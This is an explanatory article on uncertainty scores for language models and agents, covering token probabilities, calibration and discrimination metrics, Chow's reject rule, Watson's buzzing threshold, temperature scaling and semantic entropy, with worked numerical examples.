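# Uncertainty scores from language models as a way to detect agent failure

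## What is an uncertainty score, and how is it judged?

An uncertainty score is a number that estimates how likely a language model's output is to be wrong, or at least ranks outputs by that likelihood. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks trained to predict text. A confidence score is the same number reversed, so that high values mean probable success. Researchers developed most of these scores for models that give one answer to one question. Companies now also run the models as agents, which search databases, edit files and book flights over many steps, often on too many tasks for people to check every result. With a score that picked out the failed attempts, operators would know which results to check.

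### From tokens to an agent's run

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ), where uᵢ is the logit of token i.

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77 of being the next token. The loop runs until the model produces an end marker or reaches a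 length limit. The full text generated for one input is called a completion.

A token probability is the probability the model gave to a token in the completion, given everything before it. Programmers mostly work with its natural logarithm, the logprob. OpenAI's programming guide *Using logprobs* (2023) explains that a probability of 100% has a logprob of 0.0, and lower probabilities have negative logprobs. Logarithms are convenient because they turn multiplication into addition. In a textbook example, "all" has a logprob of −0.82 and "the" has one of −0.26. Their sum is −1.08, so the probability of the two-word continuation is exp(−1.08), or about 0.34.

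If the software always picks the most probable token, the same input yields the same text every time. More often, it divides the logits by a setting called temperature, computes the probabilities from the result, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, while a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally probable. Because of this random draw, two completions of the same input can differ, and so can two attempts at the same task.

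An agent is a language model inside a loop. Software called a harness carries out the actions specified in the model's completions and returns the results. If a customer wants a flight, for example, the first completion may be a question about the customer's ID. The harness sends the question to the customer, appends the reply to the text and calls the model again. The next completion may be a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments. The harness executes the function, appends the database's output and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a closing message. The full sequence of steps, including tool calls and their results, is called a run, or a trajectory in many papers.

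*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the process formally. At turn i, the agent takes an action Aᵢ, drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the last observation and the state of the environment. The environment then returns a new observation Oᵢ. Its state includes the log of everything exchanged so far, which the agent can read, and the contents of the database, which the agent sees only through the results of its tool calls. The model's token probabilities for its own text cover its actions, but not the customer's answers or the database records. A run can fail because one of those answers or records was incomplete or out of date.

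Agent failure means a run that ends without achieving the task, according to a check of its outcome. The agent's closing message is a poor guide to that outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the developer of Claude, gives the example of a flight agent whose last message announces a booking. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For a coding agent the check is usually a set of software tests, and for a factual question it can be a reference answer. These checks can be wrong. Anthropic reports that in one booking problem its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the benchmark marked the run as a failure. An agent can also succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in another, so the label applies only to a single run. An agent that succeeds in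 75% of attempts has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

### Where a score comes from

An uncertainty score can be computed from the token probabilities of the completion. These exist as soon as the model has produced its text, so *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) points out that such a score adds no waiting time and no cost beyond that of the completion. However, many providers do not supply the probabilities. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that support for request settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which produce a long reasoning trace before they answer. A developer who has the probabilities must also choose which tokens to count (only the tool calls and messages, say, or the reasoning as well) and which formula to use to combine hundreds of them into one number.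 A high token probability shows only that the model strongly favoured that text, which can still be false.

A second source is the model's own statement about its work. For stated confidence, the developer prompts the model to write down a probability. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, adapt this to agents by giving the model the transcript of its run up to the last action and asking whether the run succeeded, yes or no, and how probable it is that this answer is right. A "no" with probability 0.8 counts as a confidence of 0.2 that the run succeeded. Another form, P(True), comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their prompt repeats the question, shows the proposed answer, and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability the model assigns to the "True" option as its next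 token. Stated confidence works with any model because it requires only text, while P(True) requires access to token probabilities, though only for a single token. Both usually require one extra call with a very short reply, but the input to that call is the transcript, which can be long for an agent.

Resampling agreement requires no access to the model's internals. The developer runs the model several times on the same input, at a temperature above zero, and measures how far the results agree. For short answers, the simplest measure is the exact match rate, the share of m extra answers identical to the original. If three of four extra answers match, the score is 0.75. Agents need a looser comparison, since two successful runs rarely consist of the same text. One option in Bouchard and Chauhan's 2026 paper compares the sets of tools that two runs used, dividing the number of tools common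 to both by the number that appear in either. If one run used search, read and book, and another used only search and book, the score is two thirds. Another option gives a second model both transcripts and has it judge whether they reached the same outcome. Three extra runs bring the total cost to roughly four times that of a single run, plus the cost of the comparison. The extra runs also need a copy of the environment, so that they don't repeat real actions such as booking a flight. Agreement doesn't prove success, because a model can make the same mistake in every run.

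### Ranking runs and stating odds

A score is judged on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank runs, giving successful ones higher confidence than failed ones. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual success rate, so 80% of runs with a confidence of 0.8 should succeed. Some scores can only rank runs. For instance, the average logprob of a completion is zero or a negative number with no lower limit, so a developer must map it onto a scale from 0 to 1 before reading it as a chance of success.

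The ten runs below are invented. Six succeeded and four failed.

| Run | Confidence score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | success |
| B | 0.90 | success |
| C | 0.85 | failure |
| D | 0.80 | success |
| E | 0.75 | success |
| F | 0.70 | success |
| G | 0.60 | failure |
| H | 0.50 | success |
| I | 0.40 | failure |
| J | 0.30 | failure |

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but there is an easier way to define it. Pick one successful run and one failed run at random. AUROC is the probability that the successful one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

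AUROC = Pr(cᵢ > cⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0) + ½ Pr(cᵢ = cⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0)

Here c is the confidence score, and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs of one success and one failure. Runs A and B each score higher than all four failures. D, E and F each score higher than three, because C, a failure, ranks above them. H scores higher than two. The scores put 19 of the 24 pairs in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 19/24, or 0.79. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

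For calibration the common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the runs into M groups, or bins, with similar scores. In each bin the evaluator takes the gap between the average confidence and the actual success rate, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of runs:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |success rateₘ − average confidenceₘ|

With two bins of five, runs A to E have an average confidence of 0.85 and a success rate of 0.80, a gap of 0.05. Runs F to J have an average confidence of 0.50 and a success rate of 0.40, a gap of 0.10. The ECE is 0.075, which looks good, but with five bins of two runs each, the same scores and results give 0.215. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) caution in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the number of bins and how they are drawn can change which method scores better. Ten runs are far too few for a stable figure,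 but the ECE depends on the bins even with more data, and it is hard to interpret when reported without them.

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the result:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − Yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Run A contributes (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the sum, while run C, which failed with a confidence of 0.85, contributes (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225, about two fifths of the total for all ten runs. The sum is 1.7875, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.179. Giving every run a confidence of 0.5 would produce a Brier score of 0.25.

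A score can do well on one of the three measures and badly on another. Suppose a developer gives every run a score of 0.6, the overall success rate. All ten runs fall into one bin, where average confidence and success rate are both 0.6, so the ECE is zero and the score is perfectly calibrated. But all 24 pairs are ties, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score is useless for finding a failed run. If the developer instead halves each of the original scores, the order of the runs stays the same and so does the AUROC, but the scores are now much too low.

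| Scores for the ten runs | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 0.075 | 0.179 |
| Original, halved | 0.79 | 0.263 | 0.265 |
| 0.6 for every run | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |

The ECE values for the first two rows use two bins. The Brier score is worse for the constant than for the original because it depends on both calibration and discrimination. Lin and colleagues describe the standard decomposition into three parts. The first measures miscalibration, the second is subtracted and measures how well the score separates likely successes from likely failures, and the third depends only on the overall success rate. For the constant score, the first two parts are zero, so the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The halved score has the worst Brier score, but it is easier to repair than the constant because a developer can see from records of past runs that the numbers are too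 low and scale them up. Rescaling cannot help the constant, which contains no information about how runs differ. Discrimination is therefore the first requirement for detecting failures, although calibration also matters when someone wants to treat the score as a probability.

### What a failure detector is for

To use a score as a failure detector, someone sets a threshold and flags every run that scores below it. With a threshold of 0.65 in the invented table, the detector flags G, H, I and J. It catches three of the four failures, misses C, and raises one false alarm, over H. Catching C would require a threshold above 0.85, which would flag eight of the ten runs, including four successful ones. The best threshold depends on how bad missed failures are compared with false alarms.

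The right response to a flag depends partly on when it arrives. During a run, the harness can stop the agent before it spends more money or does damage. The agent can also ask the customer a question, for example to clarify ambiguous travel dates before paying for a ticket. After a run, the harness can discard the result and try again. For agents that carry out long research tasks, *Last Step Matters* (2026) recommends basing that decision on confidence at the final step. The system can also call a person, but this makes sense only if the person is likely to do enough better to justify the interruption.

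Even a well-calibrated chance of failure is not enough to decide which of these to choose. Lin and colleagues instead use the expected benefit of stepping in at a given moment compared with letting the agent continue. For example, two runs may each have a 30% chance of failing. One agent is about to open a file that may be the wrong one, and its run can go on because the mistake is easy to undo. The other is about to send an email to what may be the wrong recipient, so someone should be called before it is sent.

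## How were model probabilities used to catch errors before generative AI?

Long before language models, engineers worked out how to set the threshold at which a machine reading printed characters should call in a person. In 1957 C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, described a system for reading numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents (reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, and the system either named the character or, if the signal was ambiguous, rejected it. Chow weighted each kind of mistake separately, because reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine.

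### From costs to a threshold

A character reader is a classifier, a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, and it can supply a probability for every label. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes what researchers now call Chow's rule. The reader accepts the most probable label if its probability reaches a threshold. Otherwise it rejects the input, which goes to a second scan or to a person. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections.

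The threshold follows from two costs. Let p be the probability of the top label. Accepting that label costs nothing if it is right and C(error) if it is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p) · C(error). Sending the input to a person costs C(referral) either way. Referral is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) · C(error) > C(referral), or p < 1 − C(referral) / C(error)

If an error has a loss of 10 and a referral has a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.9. The expected loss from accepting an answer is 0.5 at p = 0.95 and 2 at p = 0.8, compared with 1 for a referral. The formula assumes that the person always gets the answer right. If the person is wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss from a referral rises to 1.5 and the threshold drops to 0.85.

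With these penalties, the ten invented runs in the previous section would total 40 if nobody checked them. The threshold of 0.65 refers four runs and misses one failure, which reduces the total to 14. Chow's threshold of 0.9 refers eight runs and misses no failures, for a total of 8, only slightly below the 10 for checking every run. Chow pointed out that rejection in character readers also turns away some characters that the machine would have read correctly.

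The 1970 paper also shows how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without checking which characters were misread. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.88 accepts another 2% of all characters. Each has a 10% to 12% chance of being wrong, so about 11% of them will be errors, which adds about 0.22 percentage points to the error rate. Adding up these increases, from the strictest threshold down to the one in use, gives the total error rate.

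Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities, especially near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a referral is a fifth as bad as an error, which puts the threshold at 0.8. The decision is then the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But if the estimates are wrong around 0.8, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals, and a separate threshold for each label can do better.

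### Watson's decision to answer

IBM's Watson, a computer system built to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, used a threshold of this kind in public. Contestants press a buzzer to answer, then gain the question's dollar value if they are right and lose the same amount if they are wrong. There is no direct penalty for staying silent. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues explain in *Building Watson* (2010) that the system therefore needed to reliably estimate, within about three seconds, its chance of being right.

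Watson had no fixed list of answers, so its search components produced several hundred candidates for each question. More than 50 scoring components then rated the evidence for them. One component compared dates. For a question about who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, it ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, but kept Cervantes. A model trained on questions with known answers combined the ratings into a single confidence score for the best candidate.

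Selective prediction means answering only when confidence is high enough. Ferrucci and colleagues measured it by the percentage of questions answered and by precision, the share of those answers that were right. To show the value of good confidence scores, they compare two imaginary systems that both know the answer to 40% of the questions. If the system with perfect confidence scores answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about, that half includes everything it knows, so its precision is 80%. The other system has uninformative scores, and its precision stays at 40% however few questions it answers.

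Real systems fell between the two. PIQUANT, an earlier IBM question-answering system, got 13% of a sample of *Jeopardy!* questions right, but it got 47% right among the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A plain text search beat a database look-up when both had to answer every question, but the text search's scores hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. When Watson answered 70% of the questions, its precision was about 70% by the end of 2008 and about 85% by the time of the 2010 article. Past champions had typically answered 40% to 50% of the questions in a game with precision of 85% to 95%, though they could only answer when they were first to the buzzer.

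*Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014) puts the usual threshold for pressing the buzzer near 50%. For a question worth D dollars, answering changes the score by pD − (1 − p)D on average, which is positive when p is above one half. Human contestants who heard about the figure often thought it was too low. The developers' later analysis suggested that it was, if anything, too high, because silence gives the opponents a chance to score. Let G be the gain in the probability of winning the game from a right answer, and N the change from staying silent, which is negative. A wrong answer loses about G and also leaves the question to the opponents, so answering at confidence c is worthwhile when

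cG + (1 − c)(N − G) ≥ N, or c ≥ G / (2G − N)

For a $1,000 question early in the game, simulations gave G = 3.25 and N = −0.96 percentage points, which put the threshold at 43.6%. The developers still considered 50% prudent, partly because Watson was slightly overconfident in that range.

Near the end of a game, Watson's confidence threshold for answering could change a lot, even though the confidence score still meant the same thing. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 before the last ordinary question, worth $800, and its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800. The calculated threshold was zero, because a right answer would have put Watson out of reach and a wrong one would have left it no worse off than not answering.

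Customer-service chatbots used a classifier to sort each message into one of a fixed list of intents, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. If the top intent scored below a set level, the software asked the customer to rephrase or passed the conversation to an employee.

### The top probability as an error detector

Watson's confidence came from a model built for the purpose. An ordinary neural network classifier already produces a probability for each label through softmax, and the cheapest possible score is the largest of these, known as the maximum softmax probability:

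c(x) = maxₖ p(y = k | x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested how well this score detects errors. They trained classifiers for images and text, ran them on test examples with known labels, and compared the scores of correct and incorrect predictions.

| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Average top probability when wrong |
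|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Photographs, 10 categories | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Photographs, 100 categories | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3% | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.69 |

The score ranked predictions well in every task, but it was a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction was correct. The digits that the network got wrong still had an average top probability of 0.86.

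AUROC also makes the task look easier than it is when errors are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged items that are real errors, averaged over all thresholds. For digits it was 0.48, compared with 0.017 for random flagging. The model's probabilities helped a lot, but about half of the flags would still have been false alarms.

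This design suited speech recognition less well because the network produced a sequence of speech sounds, which could be wrong in one place or in twenty. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore left out the error-detection test and tested only whether the score could separate clean recordings from unusual ones. They also had to leave the "blank" symbol out of the score, because the network predicted it with high confidence at most moments, which obscured the more informative probabilities. With that change, the AUROC was 0.97 across recordings with background noise and recordings in Chinese. In machine translation, where a sentence can also be partly right, researchers trained separate quality-estimation models on translations that people had rated or corrected.

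The maximum softmax probability required no extra computation and worked with any classifier, so it became the standard point of comparison. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a general-purpose baseline that was not easy to beat.

### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.9 works as intended only if predictions made with 0.9 confidence are right about 90% of the time. In the mid-2000s, neural networks typically came close to this on tasks with two labels. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that larger, more recent networks did not. They trained networks on six image datasets and four document datasets and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 bins. On photographs in 100 categories, a five-layer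 network with a 1990s design had an ECE of 0.049. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 0.165 and its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

The probable reason is how the networks are trained. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce this loss by raising the probabilities further towards 1. Guo and colleagues saw this effect late in the training of one 110-layer network, when its error rate on unseen images fell from 29% to 27% but its loss on those images got worse. They also found that calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less use of a technique that keeps their weights small, though they did not claim to have proved the cause.

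Their remedy, temperature scaling, has a single adjustable number. The developer divides the logits by a temperature T, as in sampling from a language model, but uses the result only to report confidence:

c(x) = maxₖ softmax(u / T)ₖ

With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the top label has a probability of 0.87 at T = 1 and 0.67 at T = 2. The order of the labels stays the same, so the classifier's answers and accuracy don't change. To choose T, the developer takes labelled examples that the network did not train on and searches for the value that gives their correct labels the highest likelihood, which takes a fraction of a second.

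| Classifier | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 100 categories (110 layers) | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| Photographs, 1,000 categories (152 layers) | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| Newsgroup posts, 20 subjects | 0.080 | 0.041 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.066 | 0.018 |
| News stories, 8 subjects | 0.009 | 0.009 |

More flexible corrections often did worse than temperature scaling. One that fitted a matrix of numbers instead of a single temperature raised the ECE of the 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.255, because it had too many numbers to fit with too few examples. The networks' overconfidence was evidently consistent enough that a single temperature could remove most of it. However, temperature scaling does little to improve discrimination. With two labels it doesn't change the ranking of the inputs, so the AUROC stays the same, and with more labels the ranking can get somewhat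 better or worse.

Language models soon took over many of the text tasks. BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) were first trained on large amounts of general text, then trained further as classifiers. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) tested both on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same, and which of four sentences best continues a story. On test data like the training data, the ECE was between 0.018 and 0.027 without any correction, and temperature scaling lowered it to about 0.01 or less. Both models were far larger and more accurate than the older networks in the comparison, and they were also better calibrated on two of the three tasks, so size alone did not make a classifier overconfident.

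### Where the method failed

Several advantages of the classifiers made these results possible. Each prediction was a label from a fixed list, so it was clearly right or wrong and had one probability, whereas a completion has a probability for each token. Developers had labelled examples for fitting a temperature or a threshold. They also had access to the model itself, including its logits and inner layers, which users of a commercial language model often lack.

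A network's inner layers could be more informative than its final probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a second component to a speech classifier that tried to reconstruct the input from the network's inner layers, and trained a small detector on the result. The average AUROC for telling normal recordings from distorted or foreign ones rose from 0.80 with the maximum softmax probability to 0.97 with the detector.

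A fixed list of labels is a weakness when an input belongs to none of them. A digit classifier that receives a picture of a letter must still divide all its probability among the ten digits. Because softmax uses an exponential function, a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave their digit classifier images of random noise, its average top probability was 0.91, higher than for the real digits it misread. For printed letters, the average was 0.92. Real digits usually scored higher, so the score could separate them from noise with an AUROC of 0.90 and from letters with an AUROC of 0.85. But someone who saw only a single confidence of 0.91 would have had no reason to suspect that the image was noise.

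*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject an input. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs that resemble the training data but could plausibly have more than one label, such as a badly written digit that may be a 4 or a 9. Novelty rejection is for inputs unlike the training data. Chow's rule handles ambiguous inputs, but it catches novel ones only if the model's highest class probability happens to be low for them.

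When inputs differ from the training data, a model's probabilities often do not fall enough to match its lower accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) summarises a large 2019 comparison which found that both accuracy and calibration get worse under such a shift. Desai and Durrett measured the same effect in language models. They trained RoBERTa to choose the best continuation of a story, then tested it on HellaSWAG, a harder set of such questions designed to mislead models. Accuracy fell from 82% to 42%, while the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.018 to 0.119. Two older networks were less well calibrated on HellaSWAG, with ECEs of 0.196 and 0.404.

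Temperature scaling did not reliably fix this, because it depends on new inputs resembling the labelled examples used to choose T. When the shift was mild, from image captions to other kinds of text, a temperature fitted to the original data still reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.036 to 0.015. On HellaSWAG, temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE only from 0.119 to 0.112 and slightly increased BERT's. The best temperature for RoBERTa was 1.10 on the original questions and 2.77 on HellaSWAG, and a developer would need labelled HellaSWAG examples to find the second value.

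Desai and Durrett also tried making the model less certain during training. In label smoothing, the training target gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 instead of 1 and spreads the rest over the other labels. This cut RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG to 0.021 but raised it from 0.018 to 0.088 on the familiar questions. A developer therefore had to know in advance which kind of input the classifier would mostly receive.

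## Why is it hard to get one score out of a completion?

A classifier's top probability can serve directly as a confidence score, but a language model that answers in a sentence produces a probability for every token. To get one score, a developer has to combine these probabilities with a formula, called an aggregation rule, and different rules can rank the same answers differently. All of these rules are based on how likely the model is to write a given text, but the user wants to know how likely the text is to be correct.

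### Combining the token probabilities

The most direct rule multiplies the probabilities of all L tokens in the answer. At a temperature of 1, the result is the probability that the model would write exactly this text:

product = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

The length-normalised product is the L-th root of that number, or the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

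Averaging the logprobs and exponentiating gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Many papers report its inverse, perplexity. The minimum rule uses only the lowest token probability.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France. It answers "The capital is Paris", and the four words, counted here as one token each, have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.6. If asked for a single word, the model might answer "Paris" with a probability of 0.6.

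| Answer | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital is Paris" | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| "Paris" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both answers make the same claim. The product and the minimum put the single word ahead, while the geometric mean prefers the sentence.

Mean entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model could have written but didn't. At each position, the developer computes the entropy of the probabilities over the whole vocabulary, then averages over positions:

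H = −Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v)

High entropy means the probability is widely spread. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" has the other 0.4, the entropy at that position is 0.67. If the 0.4 is instead split equally among ten cities, the entropy is 1.59. The other three rules give the same score in both cases. But mean entropy requires the probability of every candidate token, not just the ones in the answer.

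No single rule for combining token probabilities works best on every task. Bouchard and Chauhan compared the geometric mean with the minimum on answers from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to six sets of questions, using the best threshold for each score. The minimum did better on the four sets of factual and multiple-choice questions, and the geometric mean did better on both sets of maths problems. A short factual answer often depends on a single name, which may be why the probability of its least likely token is informative.

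### Wording, length and filler

In the Paris example, though, the least probable token is "The". Its probability of 0.5 probably reflects only a choice of opening, since the model could also have begun with "Paris" or "It's". *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) contrasts this with classification, where the possible outputs exclude each other, so a picture that belongs in class 17 does not also belong in class 29. A sentence usually means the same as many other sentences. If a model divides its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", each text gets a low product of token probabilities, even though the model is sure of the fact.

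The product also penalises length, because every factor is below one and each extra token lowers the score. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a product of 0.36, and a hundred such tokens have a product of 0.006. The geometric mean corrects for length, giving 0.95 in both cases. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this correction amounts to assuming that long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. Where the right answer is typically a word or two, a long answer may well be a warning sign, and normalising removes it.

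Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, measured how the reliability of uncertainty scores changes as outputs get longer. They ran two open models on question answering, maths, translation and summarising, then sorted the outputs by length. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, tracks how much the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as the least confident ones are removed. It is 0 if the scores rank outputs randomly and 1 if they rank them perfectly.

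| Score | 1–2 characters | 25–85 characters | 211–1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Mean entropy | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Token probabilities weighted by relevance | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Agreement in meaning among several samples | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Normalising for length did not stop the decline. Length may not be the only cause, because the groups contain different tasks. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, while a worked maths solution runs to more than a hundred tokens. The long outputs could still be ranked, as the last row shows. A score based on resampling agreement worked about as well on them as on the shortest outputs, though it took several times as much computation.

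The weighted score in the fourth row is meant to reduce the effect of filler. Most tokens in a sentence are there for grammar, and in "The capital is Paris" only the last word answers the question. A rule that put all the weight on that word would score the sentence at 0.60, the same as the one-word answer. In practice, software has to estimate how relevant each token is, and the weighted score in the table is almost identical to the plain geometric mean. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that weighting tokens by importance made scores worse in most settings, and that length normalisation was harmful in nearly all of them.

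### Several claims, or several right answers

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) argues that a single score for a long answer is of little use because it cannot show which claims to doubt. The paper contrasts "Who is the author of the novel 1984?", which has a one-line answer, with "Who is George Orwell?", which calls for a paragraph that may mix true and false claims. A false claim near the start can also lead to further false claims, because each token's probability depends on the text so far. If a biography begins with the wrong home town, the name of a school in that town may then get a high probability.

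The usual remedy is to split the answer into claims and score each one. Vashurin and colleagues did this for biographies of 100 people, using GPT-4 to extract the claims and check them. One English-language model produced 2,499 claims, about a fifth of them unsupported. Scoring each claim by the product of its token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.65 for detecting unsupported claims. Another method reached 0.74 by replacing individual tokens with other candidates from the model and checking whether the claim's meaning changed. With this method, a choice between "film" and "movie" should barely affect the uncertainty score.

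Bakman and colleagues tried turning each claim into a question. The model answers the question from scratch, and the developer scores that answer instead of the claim. If that answer disagrees with the original claim, the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty. This worked better than scoring the claim as an answer to the original question, and averaging over five questions per claim usually helped. But the scores still performed clearly worse than on short trivia questions, and every claim needed several extra model calls.

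An ambiguous question has the opposite problem, because each answer makes one claim but several answers could be right. The capital of Georgia is Tbilisi if the user means the country and Atlanta if they mean the US state. If a model gives each city a probability of 0.5, either answer scores 0.5. An answer also scores 0.5 when the question makes clear which Georgia is meant but the model splits its probability evenly between the right city and a wrong one. The agent should ask the user which Georgia they mean in the first case and look up the capital in the second, but the score doesn't distinguish the two. An open request such as "name a French city" spreads the probability over dozens of correct answers. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help with ambiguous or open questions, because the correct answers have different meanings.

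### The probability of a text is not the probability of being right

These difficulties have a common root. For a question x, the token probabilities give the developer

P(the model writes text s | x)

For a classifier, that is already the probability of a complete answer, because each label stands for one meaning. For a language model, the probability of an answer's meaning c is a sum over all the texts that express it:

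P(the model gives an answer meaning c | x) = Σ P(s | x), over every text s that means c

Nobody can compute this sum exactly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens. Kuhn and colleagues say this is why they test scores with AUROC rather than the Brier score, which would need the total probability of every way of stating the right answer.

Even the exact sum would give only the probability that the model answers "Paris", while the user wants the probability that Paris is correct. The two match only if the model is right about as often as its probabilities imply, which isn't guaranteed. A model may have learned a popular mistake from its training text and repeat it with a probability of 0.99. Post-training can shift the probabilities further. Developers of classifiers could correct such a mismatch with a temperature, but for free text, developers first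 have to find a suitable score to correct.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues proposed estimating the sum over meanings from a few samples. Their score, semantic entropy, is a form of resampling agreement that measures how widely the model's answers spread over different meanings. Computing it takes three steps.

The developer first samples several answers to the same question. Suppose five sampled answers to "What is the capital of France?" are "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris", "Lyon" and "France's capital is Paris".

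Next, software sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The check has to include the question, because the word "Paris" entails nothing by itself. A smaller language model trained to recognise entailment can do the check. Kuhn and colleagues' model was right 93% to 96% of the time on 300 pairs they had labelled by hand. In the example, four answers form one group and "Lyon" forms another.

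The last step is to compute the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Without token probabilities, P(c) is the share of samples in the group. The shares here are 0.8 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.50. It would have been 1.61, the maximum for five samples, if the software had treated the five texts as five different answers, and zero if all five had meant Paris. With token probabilities, the developer adds up the probabilities of the texts in each group. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three texts but 0.33 over the two meanings.

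Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four models from the open OPT family, the largest with 30 billion parameters. With ten samples per trivia question, the largest model gave an average of 1.9 distinct answers when it was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Counting the distinct answers gave an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy raised it to 0.83. A sampling temperature of 0.5 worked best, because the samples hardly differed when the temperature was too low and became less accurate when it was too high.

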